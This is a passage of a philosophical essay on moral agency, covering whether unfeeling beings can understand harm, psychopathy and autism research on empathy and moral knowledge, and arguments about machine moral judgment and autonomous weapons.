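One weakness in this argument is that Kaitlyn and Thea do have feelings. Even if any one desire can exist without feeling, it may not follow that all of a being's desires could, just as a person who can skip any one meal can't skip them all. Perhaps Thea's wish for a marker counts as a desire only because she enjoys some things and dislikes others. Semler traces the wish back to Thea's desire to share her knowledge, which doesn't seem to involve a feeling either, but allows that Thea's ultimate aim might involve some felt fulfilment. This weakness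 doesn't matter if a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. But if wanting something ultimately depends on being able to enjoy or mind things, Véliz may be right that the robot doesn't want anything.

Véliz's example of the woman's foot gives some support to Semler, however. Suppose two zombies, Zed and Zoe, each step off a woman's foot when she says it hurts. Zed only wants to avoid complaints, so he would have stayed there if she had been too shy to speak. Zoe wants the woman not to be in pain. She would have moved without being asked, would have moved faster if a bone had been about to break, and wouldn't have worried about standing on an artificial foot. We would naturally say that Zoe treats the woman's pain as a reason and Zed doesn't, although neither feels anything. Véliz is right to distinguish acting for a reason from merely producing the right behaviour,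 but Zed and Zoe differ in this way too, so the distinction can't simply be between feeling and not feeling.

### Does understanding harm require having felt pain?

Véliz could reply that Zoe still doesn't understand *why* pain matters. But she and Semler disagree less than it might seem, because neither thinks that a moral agent must have experienced every harm it could do. Véliz says that someone who has never given birth can empathize with a woman in labour. We would also blame someone born unable to feel physical pain for breaking a man's leg to save 5 minutes, though such a person still knows what it is like to be sad or frightened. The question is whether a moral agent must have had at least *some* experience of this kind, which Semler calls a "kernel" of phenomenal experience.

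Semler argues that such a kernel matters less than we might think. Mel's having been sad doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend might well object if she said she did. People can also understand that something matters morally, such as being a refugee, without having been through it. If a man had to have been in a woman's position to understand how her colleagues were wronging her, he would have too easy an excuse for treating her the same way. Semler also cites the philosopher Lidal Dror's point that what really matters is *that* someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly what the hurt feels like.

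One of Semler's examples is the octopus. We have no idea what it is like to be one, but we can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. She concludes that this understanding doesn't come from our own experience.

These examples show that people can understand harms very different from any they have suffered, but not that they could do so if they had never suffered at all. Mel may need her experience of sadness to begin to understand depression, even if it isn't enough on its own. The octopus example may even support Véliz's view. When we think that an octopus is suffering, we suppose that its experience feels bad, as our own suffering does. Perhaps we know what "feels bad" means only because some things have felt bad to us.

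Semler recognizes this gap and says that, to show the kernel is necessary, someone would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt any, is not enough to understand that causing it is wrong. They would also have to explain how having felt some pain helps a person understand morality more broadly.

Véliz at least partly answers the second question. People use their own experience to imagine what an action would do to others, and the thought of it can stop them. But this shows only how people do it. There may be other ways, just as pilots can judge their height by looking out of the window or by reading an altimeter. To show that feeling is necessary, Véliz would have to show that nothing else could serve the same function.

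Véliz has more trouble with the first question. An unfeeling being wouldn't know what pain feels like, but she needs to show that without this knowledge it can't grasp that pain counts against an action. Zoe seems to grasp this, unless grasping a reason involves more than giving it the right weight in one's decisions and being able to explain why. Véliz thinks it does, because a reason has to matter to the agent. But if mattering has to involve feeling, her argument assumes what she needs to prove.

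Semler has to show that an unfeeling being could learn why pain matters, instead of repeating what people had told it. New cases would be a good test of this. Suppose nobody has ever told the being about embarrassment, and it sees a boy go red and run away when his classmates laugh at his singing. If he then avoids music lessons, it might work out that they hurt him. But people also avoid foods they merely dislike, and they choose to watch films that make them cry, so the being would need a very good theory of what people mind and why. A person who has been embarrassed could find out more easily. This suggests that feeling is extremely useful, though a being might still manage without it.

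Thought experiments about zombies can't settle whether it would, because philosophers stipulate that a zombie does everything a person does. They can also reach opposite conclusions about the same zombie. Semler imagines one that has harmed somebody, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. Véliz would say that it can't be responsible, because it has no idea what being harmed feels like.

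Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim that one could is therefore to some extent speculative. She calls this a limitation of her argument, but says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

Corporations aren't clearly an exception, although they aren't conscious as such and some philosophers hold that they are moral agents. Semler notes that corporations have conscious members, and her opponents can say that any moral agency a corporation has depends on that of its members. If a company's directors realize that its factory is poisoning a river, for example, they can draw on their own experience of being ill in deciding to close the factory.

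## What psychopathy and autism show about empathy and moral knowledge

Psychologists can study people who seem to lack some of the capacities that philosophers think moral agency requires. Philosophers have mostly discussed psychopaths and autistic people. Psychopaths supposedly lack empathy and guilt, and many treat other people terribly. Autistic people often have trouble working out what others think and feel, but many are scrupulous about doing the right thing. If both groups lack empathy and only psychopaths lack a conscience, having a conscience presumably depends on something other than empathy.

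Researchers usually identify psychopaths with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A clinician interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual threshold is 25 or 30 out of 40. Some items concern emotions and relationships, such as shallow feelings and lack of remorse, and others concern conduct, such as impulsiveness and early crime. Because lack of empathy is on the checklist, a high score can't be independent evidence that someone lacks it.

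### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

The best-known separate test is the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. The experimenter describes a child committing a moral transgression, such as hitting a classmate, or a conventional one, such as talking in class. The experimenter then asks how serious the act is, why it is wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three can tell the two kinds of act apart, saying that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but that hitting would still be wrong.

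In 1995 James Blair gave this task to 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that they were patients in psychiatric hospitals with the legal classification of Psychopathic Disorder. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair thought that most children learn to avoid hurting people because they find other people's distress unpleasant. A child who isn't bothered by that distress would learn only that hitting is against the rules.

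However, the psychopaths tended to say that even talking in class was wrong whatever the teacher said, which is the opposite of the mistake this explanation suggests. If they had thought hitting was only against the school rules, they should have said it was fine once the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were hoping for release and wanted to seem reformed. Levy points out that their answers could also mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral rule.

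Later results are mixed. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, tested 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low. When the normal rules applied, the three groups distinguished moral from conventional transgressions equally well. Unlike Blair's adults, the high scorers tended to see both kinds of transgression as more permissible than the low scorers did. According to Levy, though, the boys could not reliably tell moral wrongs from conventional ones when answering the question about permission.

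Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove prisoners' incentive to condemn every act in order to look good. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, and the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

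Levy objects that this version asked a different question. Blair's participants said what they themselves thought was wrong, while these prisoners had to say what most people would think. Knowing that the list divided equally also helped them. A man with no opinion about any of eight acts could rank them by how angry they seem to make people and draw a line after the fourth. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the prisoners were working out how other people use moral words. Those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist also did worse, although the total score made no difference. So the experiment shows that psychopaths can learn which acts other people consider morally wrong, but it doesn't show whether they agree.

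Even if Blair was right, psychopaths could meet Himma's knowledge condition. Someone who thinks talking in class is wrong even if the teacher allows it will think the same about hitting, so he gets the clear cases right. He might still lack moral *understanding*. If hitting is wrong because it hurts, it is wrong even with the teacher's permission, and a person who can't work this out hasn't grasped why it is wrong.

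However, the task is a crude test of understanding. Boxers can give each other permission to throw punches. Levy suggests that pinching someone, though a moral transgression, is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. And someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them thinks morality depends on an authority, but no one would say this makes him incapable of moral understanding.

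### Dilemmas and questionnaires

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy men. Each man considered 21 cases in which he could harm someone to bring about a better result overall. In 7 of them the harm was impersonal, like flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and their answers did not differ significantly. However, the psychopaths' levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly during a stressful test, while the other men's did.

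Cima and colleagues infer that a person can make normal moral judgments without normal emotions. But the men were asked "Would you do this?", and someone can answer that without considering whether the act is wrong. In four of the dilemmas, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often, and with only 14 psychopaths it is hard to tell a real difference of that size from chance. The dilemmas also didn't measure whether anyone cared about right and wrong. The title's second claim, that psychopaths don't care, relies mainly on how they behave outside the laboratory.

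*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used dilemmas like these. Others described a case, such as a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and asked people which reasons mattered most. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, which means that psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopaths do not have a pronounced, general moral deficit, though they may differ subtly from other people.

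This is good evidence against a dramatic difference in how people answer these questions. It is weaker evidence about people with severe psychopathy, because roughly nine in ten participants were students or other members of the public, most of whom had rated their own personality in a questionnaire. The analysis also counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a deficit, although utilitarians think this is often right. It did not cover the moral/conventional task.

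Marshall and colleagues separately analysed questionnaires about which concerns people find morally relevant. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (r = −0.26) and somewhat less to fairness (r = −0.17), but their concern for loyalty was nearly normal. This fits the idea that psychopathy makes people less sensitive to suffering, which gives some support to those who emphasize moral sensibilities. But many people give harm too little weight simply because they are selfish, which is different from being unable to see that harm counts at all.

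Standard dilemmas may also miss the problem because, as *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues, people can often answer them by applying abstract principles. The study tested judgments about injuring people and about frightening them separately, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear. A man might know that breaking someone's arm is wrong because everybody says so, but he is less likely to have been told that it is wrong to scare a stranger by following them home in the dark for fun.

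In *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* (2020), Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed research on people assessed with Hare's checklists and found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that such people have deficits in moral judgment. But according to a later study quoted by Ethical Psychology, the review considered only traditional moral dilemmas. Newer sets of dilemmas vary separately whether an act would do more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids it, so researchers can distinguish people who want to save more lives from people who don't mind breaking moral rules. People with more psychopathic traits seem to give less weight to the rules.

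*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a further study in which some people judged which actions they personally found acceptable, and others judged which actions society would find acceptable. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The participants were ordinary online workers, so the study provides little evidence about prisoners, but it covers both questions that Levy distinguishes.

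### Do psychopaths believe what they say about right and wrong?

Levy accepts that psychopaths can learn moral rules but denies that this gives them moral knowledge. To know that something is wrong, a person has to believe it is. The planner on her morality course learned what other people call wrong, and Levy thinks many psychopaths are in a similar position. He predicts that they would deny that some moral rules apply to them if researchers asked the right questions and they had no reason to impress anybody.

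Levy also argues that this kind of ignorance should reduce blame. Suppose a psychopath lives in a slave-owning society and doesn't bother to join the hunt for an escaped slave. His neighbours think he is breaking a moral rule, but he hasn't done anything wrong. If he later beats someone up, he does break a moral rule. Levy says the two cases are the same to the psychopath, because each time he ignores a rule that matters only to other people.

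Philosophers who hold psychopaths responsible have several replies. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols suggest that psychopaths might learn moral rules without empathy. Others say that knowing an act is against the rules is enough for some blame, or that we can blame psychopaths because their actions show so little concern for others. Levy himself allows that psychopaths might grasp parts of morality that don't depend on suffering, such as some of the virtues, so his argument doesn't show that they lack all moral knowledge.

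Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers who found no deficit in the 109 prisoners, now thinks that psychopaths do lack something important. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes a test in which prisoners briefly saw a word before responding to something else. Words such as "murder" automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners with low psychopathy scores, but did so much less or not at all in those with high scores, even though unpleasant things unrelated to morality affected them normally. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating that breaking them is wrong, and that courts should send them to secure treatment instead of punishing them as ordinary offenders.

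The responses are hard to fake because they take less than a second, so this test is more informative than an interview with someone who lies fluently. But reacting automatically differs from appreciating that an act is wrong. A homicide detective of thirty years may no longer react to the word "murder", and a man raised in a strict religion may flinch at "blasphemy" long after deciding that blasphemy is not wrong. The test seems to measure whether moral wrongs move people, so it bears more directly on moral sensibilities than on moral knowledge.

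Ramplin and Ayob, in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, distinguish the exempting view, on which psychopaths are not moral agents at all, from the mitigating view, on which their moral understanding is impaired but they are still at least partly responsible. Clinicians and courts tend to prefer the mitigating view, while philosophers tend to prefer the exempting one. Jalava and Griffiths (2017), in *Philosophers On Psychopaths*, argue that philosophers who excuse psychopaths have misread the data. If psychopaths as a group were blind to moral reasons, the differences in these studies should be much larger and easier to reproduce. A few individuals may still be as blind to moral reasons as the planner, but a high checklist score isn't enough to identify them.

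### Kennett's argument from autism

Jeanette Kennett's *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) uses autism to argue that moral agency does not require empathy. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Psychopaths are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. Yet many autistic people are conscientious moral agents.
4. So a lack of empathy cannot explain why psychopaths are amoral, and a person can be a moral agent without it.

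Kennett thinks that conscientious autistic people have what she calls reverence for reason, a concern to work out what they ought to do and then do it. One of her examples is Jim Sinclair, an autistic man who met someone sobbing with grief. He could tell the person was upset and that something would help, but he did not know what. Eventually he realized the person needed to be touched. Kennett takes this to show that he treated the person's distress as a reason to act and was trying to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be. She thinks psychopaths lack this concern, and that Kant was closer to the truth about moral agency than Hume.

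In *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Bollard (2013) replies that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy, while psychopaths lack affective empathy. Affective empathy is responding to another person's feelings with a fitting emotion of one's own, such as distress or concern. Elisa Aaltola defends a similar view in *Affective Empathy as Core Moral Agency* (2014) and argues that autism does not refute the claim that moral agents need affective empathy.

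Bollard cites a study in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who did notice responded emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the others did. In another study, autistic adults had trouble saying what people in photographs were feeling, but once the researchers told them, their emotional reactions were like everyone else's. Psychopaths showed the opposite pattern. In a study by Blair and colleagues, 25 psychopaths understood the thoughts and feelings of characters in stories as well as 25 other people did. But other research found that psychopaths had unusually weak physical reactions to signs of distress in people's faces and voices.

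Bollard also questions Kennett's interpretation of Sinclair. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, or he may have wanted to do whatever people normally do when someone cries. Or perhaps the sobbing upset him and he wanted to comfort the person, in which case affective empathy moved him. Sinclair's description fits all three motives. Bollard thinks even a Kantian should value affective empathy, because people who don't notice that someone is suffering can't decide whether they have a duty to help. Kant himself told people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, and thought we should cultivate our sympathetic feelings because they help us do our duty.

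If Bollard and Aaltola are right, autism is no longer a counterexample to Torrance's requirement of empathic rationality. It still counts against any view that moral agents must be *good* at cognitive empathy. Someone can fail to see that a guest is tired, but be sorry when the guest says so and make up the spare bed. Himma and Sliwa also care about failures to notice what matters, but a friend can easily correct this one by speaking up.

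### Do psychopaths and autistic people lack empathy at all?

Both sides of this debate rely on claims about empathy that researchers now dispute. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, which covered 66 studies of empathy in people assessed with Hare's checklists. The studies had 5,711 participants and reported 1,672 results, only about 11% of which were statistically significant. The reviewers conclude that there is little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy.

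If the groups did not differ, about 5% of the results would still be significant by chance, so 11% is fairly weak evidence of a difference. The studies with the best chance of detecting a difference also found one less often. But counting significant results doesn't measure how big any difference is, and the studies reported their results too patchily for the reviewers to calculate an average. Many of the tests asked people to name the emotion in a picture of a face or to describe their own empathy, and neither task shows what a person feels when somebody else is in pain. The review is a strong reason to doubt that psychopaths lack empathy altogether, but a weaker reason to think that their affective empathy is normal.

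The claim about autism also has critics. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure goes both ways, because non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. He called this the "double empathy problem". Researchers usually blame the autistic person for these misunderstandings, but if Milton is right, some of the evidence for an autistic deficit shows only that people find it harder to understand those who are unlike them.

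The dispute matters because some philosophers have drawn harsh conclusions from the supposed deficit. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), which considers the evidence for that deficit shaky, reports that Deborah Barnbaum excludes autistic people from the moral community. Nathan Stout says only that they struggle with some of the finer points of moral judgment. Barnbaum's conclusion would be hard to accept even if the evidence were better, because Sinclair could see that the sobbing person needed help and tried to work out how to give it.

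Kennett's argument depends on both psychopaths and autistic people lacking empathy, and Bollard and Aaltola's explanation depends on psychopaths lacking affective empathy. If psychopaths have ordinary empathy, neither can explain psychopathy as proposed. Comparing group averages is also a poor way to find out whether moral agency *requires* empathy. One person who had never had affective empathy, but who helped others because they needed it, would be enough to show that it doesn't. Evidence that autistic people usually have affective empathy makes it less likely that Kennett has found such a person, but it doesn't show that there couldn't be one.

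### Do psychopaths reason well about their own lives?

The comparison with the efficient planner assumes that psychopaths reason well about everything except morality. Paul Litton argued in 2008 that they also reason poorly about their own ends. Many seem to lack lasting standards for deciding which goals are worth pursuing, so they chase whatever attracts them at the moment. Levy mentions a prisoner who told interviewers he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these jobs.

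A Kantian would expect someone who is blind to moral reasons to have this kind of wider fault. That doesn't show that Kantians are right, because the two problems could have a common cause without one explaining the other. A stroke, for example, can impair both a person's speech and the use of her right arm, though speech doesn't depend on the arm. But the wider fault makes psychopaths a less useful test of what moral agency requires *beyond* practical rationality. If a man can't keep to a plan for his own life, we may want to blame him less for that reason, whatever he knows about right and wrong.

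Levy thinks the two problems are connected. He suggests that many psychopaths are bad at "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. He argues that because they have little sense of their own lives as continuing projects, they can't properly understand what they take from people they injure or kill. One murderer said that his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life". Levy concludes that such a man intends something more like harm to an animal than harm to a person, and deserves less blame.

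But a person may understand in others what he lacks himself. A man who never plans more than a few days ahead can know that his sister has spent ten years learning to play the violin. He can also know that she would lose all of it if he broke her hands, and he might even target her hands for that reason.

Levy adds that his argument may not apply to successful psychopaths, who can pursue a plan for years. They would be the closest real people to the efficient planner, and a better test of whether someone can reason well and still be unable to recognize moral reasons. They are also less likely to commit violent crimes, and so less likely to be in the prisons and secure hospitals where researchers usually look for psychopaths.

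## Moral judgment and acting for the right reasons

A successful psychopath who could stick to a plan for years might do well in the army. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) use a soldier rather like this to explain what is wrong with letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

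The codifiability argument is that no machine can make moral judgments, because morality doesn't reduce to rules. The right-reasons argument is that even a machine whose verdicts were always correct would not be acting for the right reasons.

### Why rules might not be enough

The codifiability argument runs as follows:

1. Machines can only follow rules, so a machine can make moral judgments only if some finite set of rules captures morality.
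2. No finite set of rules captures morality.
3. So machines cannot make moral judgments.

Purves and colleagues focus mostly on premise 2. They quote John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, following it mechanically would sometimes give an answer that seemed wrong. For example, a code might include the rule that you should return what you borrow, but Plato pointed out that you shouldn't return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. We could add an exception for mad friends, but then we would need another for a sane friend who is drunk and might attack his brother. We know which exceptions to add only because we can already see what matters in each case.

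Jonathan Dancy goes further with particularism, the view that a fact that counts in favour of one act can count against another. Fun is usually a reason to do something, but if a boy is tormenting a cat, his enjoyment makes it worse. If every morally relevant fact can count either way, nobody can list the facts that matter and give each a fixed weight. Margaret Little adds that no finite description can capture the background that gives a fact its moral meaning.

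Particularism is controversial, but premise 2 also has support from philosophers who favor rules. John Stuart Mill thought that almost every rule of conduct has exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, but did not rank them, so a person whose duties conflict has to study the situation and form an opinion about which is more pressing. Brad Hooker, who thinks right acts are those that the best set of rules would allow, says it can take sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. So even a person with an excellent list of rules needs something more to use it.

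Purves and colleagues leave open what that something is. They consider phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust one's principles and one's opinions about particular cases until they fit together. They think that a programmed machine could have none of these, and that this holds for all future machines and "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

### Machines that learn from examples

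Premise 1 fits the machines that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized in the twentieth century, whose programmers tried to reproduce human skills by writing down formal rules. The Gradient's essay on punishing robots calls this an outdated picture of AI. A modern neural network learns its task by adjusting its internal settings in response to examples, without anyone writing out the rules. One that learns chess becomes sensitive to whether a king is safe, although it doesn't store this as a sentence or a rule. The essay describes Noah Goodall's proposal to train self-driving cars similarly, using simulations and recordings of real crashes and near misses. People would score the possible responses as morally better or worse, and the network would learn from the scores.

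The network follows rules in the sense that a computer works out its output by arithmetic, but McDowell was talking about a different kind of rule. He denied that people could state what a good person knows as a set of principles. Computers can do some tasks even when people can't state the principles involved. For example, phones can recognize faces, though nobody can state the principles by which they recognize their sister in a crowd.

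The argument therefore seems to depend on two meanings of "rule". If rules are principles that somebody could write down and apply, premise 1 is false of machines that learn. If any mechanical procedure counts as a set of rules, premise 1 may be true, but premise 2 needs a new defence. Supporters of premise 2 would have to show that no procedure, however complicated, could respond to cases as a person with good judgment does. Examples of rules with unexpected exceptions don't show this, and it would be hard to show without implying that people can't have moral judgment if their brains work by physical laws.

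In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) similarly argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. But when a system gets most of its abilities from training, we may learn very little from its code about how it will treat a particular case.

Purves and colleagues also assumed that autonomous weapons would be narrow, able to choose targets but not to play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for a human in conversation. Such a machine probably would lack moral judgment, but because it would know too little, not because it follows rules. If almost any fact can matter morally in some situation, good judgment requires knowing about almost everything. A machine that knows only about uniforms and rifles could not tell that men firing into the air beside an open grave are mourners.

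General-purpose language models converse fluently, play chess and suggest diagnoses, so this assumption no longer holds for machines in general. A model that can describe a funeral has the information it needs to recognize the mourners. Having that information doesn't ensure that it judges well, but the difficulty of writing a moral code is no longer a good reason to think that a machine can't judge well.

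### Asking whether it would be right

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, gives a better reason to doubt that learning from examples is enough. Suppose a machine learns to predict which acts people will call wrong, and avoids those acts. Sparks would say it still isn't making moral judgments. People who make moral judgments can step back from a motive and ask whether it would be right to act on it. The machine has learned only to match people's verdicts and can't ask whether they are right, so if it had learned from a society that kept slaves, it would have had no way to object to slavery.

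The same problem can affect a machine that follows a moral theory. If it treats every moral question as being about what would produce the most happiness, it can't consider whether producing the most happiness would be right in a particular case. Sparks notes that machines that learned case by case, without general principles, might also have this problem. So his objection would apply even if Dancy were right about morality and engineers could build a machine that judged as Dancy recommends.

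Korsgaard's argument also began with the ability to step back from one's desires. Unlike her, Sparks doesn't claim that anyone who steps back is rationally committed to morality. His requirement is also less demanding than it may sound, if a moral agent needs only the ability to step back and not the habit. A ten-year-old whose father tells her to lie about her age to get a cheaper ticket may wonder whether that is all right. If she does, she has stepped back from her father's verdict, and perhaps from her own wish for the ticket.

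Sparks sees no reason to think that machines could never do this, though he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one that does. He says a machine that learns by trying to maximize a fixed reward can't question whether to pursue that reward. Stuart Russell has proposed machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Sparks finds this more promising, but points out that such a machine might become certain about what people want. Even then, it should be able to ask whether they ought to have it.

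Jenkins and Purves, two of the three people who made the codifiability argument, soon reached a more cautious conclusion. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), they argue that it will be very difficult to program machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious. An unconscious machine would lack capacities that people rely on for such decisions, such as empathy. A conscious and highly intelligent machine might have those capacities, but it might also have moral standing, and we might then wrong it by creating it to do our bidding.

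It is easier to defend the claim that this will be difficult than the claim that it is impossible. Only the problem about unconscious machines is a reason to doubt that a machine could be a moral agent. If the machine is conscious, the problem is that we might be mistreating a moral agent, as we might if we raised a child to be a servant.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes a similar difficulty for armies. An army wants weapons that can do a soldier's job without being owed the consideration a soldier is. But to be responsible for its actions, a weapon would have to reason morally as well as a human, and Madock thinks anything able to do this would deserve full moral consideration, so there would be no point in sending it instead of a person. This argument assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, which Semler denies. If she is right, an army could have a weapon that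 was responsible for its actions but could not be wronged.

### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

The right-reasons argument allows that a machine might reach the correct verdict every time. It can be put like this:

1. Anyone who decides whether people live or die in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons, because it cannot act for reasons at all.
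3. So there is a strong moral objection to letting autonomous weapons make these decisions, even if they always decide correctly.

Purves and colleagues support the argument with two imaginary soldiers. One, the racist soldier, fights in a just war of national self-defense, but he takes part because he hates the people his country is fighting. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and obeys the rules of war throughout. Purves and colleagues think it would still be wrong to deploy him, probably because he acts for the wrong reasons.

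The sociopathic soldier is unmoved by the harm he causes. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he doesn't see the harm an act would do as a reason against it. When a neighbouring country invades his own, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and goes eagerly to war. He kills scores of enemy soldiers without recognizing that their suffering is bad, and this indifference is part of what makes him so effective. He attacks only legitimate targets and never uses disproportionate force, but not for moral reasons.

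Madock describes the sociopathic soldier as killing indiscriminately, but in the original case he doesn't. Indiscriminate killing would be an obvious reason to keep him at home, whereas the case is supposed to show that something is wrong even when he kills only the people a conscientious soldier would kill. Purves and colleagues argue that if we object to sending him, we should also object to sending an autonomous weapon, which is no more able to act for moral reasons than he is. They assume that sociopaths can't appreciate moral reasons. Research on psychopaths leaves this in doubt, but because the soldier is imaginary, we can stipulate that he can't.

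Premise 1 draws on the just war tradition, which has long held that a country that goes to war must have the right intention. Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the intentions of individual soldiers. Purves and colleagues borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum to show that a person's reasons can change what he is doing. A man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is being generous, but he is being spiteful if he gives them to her only to make her boyfriend jealous.

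For premise 2, Purves and colleagues consider two common accounts of acting for a reason. On one, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together lead her to act. On the other, she has to *take* something as a reason, as when she treats a child's crying as a reason to pick him up. They think machines can't have the attitudes either account requires. Premise 2 therefore depends on the dispute between Véliz and Semler about whether a being that feels nothing could have desires or respond to reasons. Purves and colleagues are right that correct behaviour doesn't prove that a machine acts for reasons, but it doesn't follow that no machine could.

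### Moral worth

Purves and colleagues say they could also put the objection in terms of Julia Markovits's account of moral worth. An act has moral worth if the person who does it deserves moral credit for it. Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business, and who does the right thing but deserves no moral credit. Markovits explains this by saying that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Fair prices are right because customers are entitled to honest treatment, but the shopkeeper is thinking about his profits.

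Nomy Arpaly defends a similar view with an example from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, and Jim's humanity makes it right to help him. Sliwa disagrees. She thinks a morally worthy act must come from knowing that it is right, and Huck thinks that helping Jim is wrong.

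If Arpaly is right, Huck acts for a good reason despite his wrong verdict, unlike the imagined weapon, which has the right verdict but acts for no reason. Huck is a useful example for thinking about moral judgment because he sees what the situation calls for even though he would answer many questions about right and wrong incorrectly.

A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons but doesn't have to do so every time, so someone whose action lacks moral worth can still be a moral agent. Kant's shopkeeper is one, although his fair prices have no moral worth. So is the racist soldier, who fights out of hatred. We blame him because he could presumably fight to protect his neighbours instead.

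### A strong objection, but not a ban

Purves and colleagues think the right-reasons argument always gives a strong reason against letting autonomous weapons make life-or-death decisions, but that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, an ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. A smart landmine that spared civilians would be choosing whom to kill, so the argument applies to it but not to the ordinary mine. The smart mine might still be the better weapon because it would kill fewer innocent people.

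They distinguish three kinds of mistake to explain how a weapon without moral judgment might outperform soldiers. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a practical mistake if he aims correctly but is so tired that he misses, and a moral mistake if he has all the facts and still draws the wrong moral conclusion. A fast machine that never gets tired might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Armies might therefore have good reason to use it, even though it couldn't tell what mattered in an unusual case.

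Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that the argument would also count against self-driving cars, which sometimes have to make decisions that could kill someone. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and seldom have to make such decisions. They also accept that any machine should have to meet a high standard before it makes morally serious decisions. Dombrovszki answers that the number of killings is a poor way to distinguish cars from autonomous weapons, because enemy soldiers are legitimate targets and only accidental killings of civilians should count.

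Dombrovszki also rejects premise 1. He argues that commanders bear the responsibility in an army, so it may be enough if *they* give their orders with the right intention. Armies want machines without a moral sense because such machines will follow orders precisely, so he calls the resemblance to a sociopath "not a bug, but a feature". Purves and colleagues point out that we care about police officers' intentions even when they act in an official role. But this seems to show only that intentions affect what we think of the officer. If she arrests the right suspect and follows procedure, but does it because she hates his family, we may think badly of her without concluding that it was wrong to send her.

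### Are bad reasons worse than none?

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that an autonomous weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right ones but might not. If we consider only reasons for acting, Young thinks human troops would be preferable only if they were ideal, and even then the lives that autonomous weapons could save might count in the weapons' favour. Young also doesn't think we would have grounds to prefer human troops if a weapon's behaviour expressed its commanders' reasons for deploying it.

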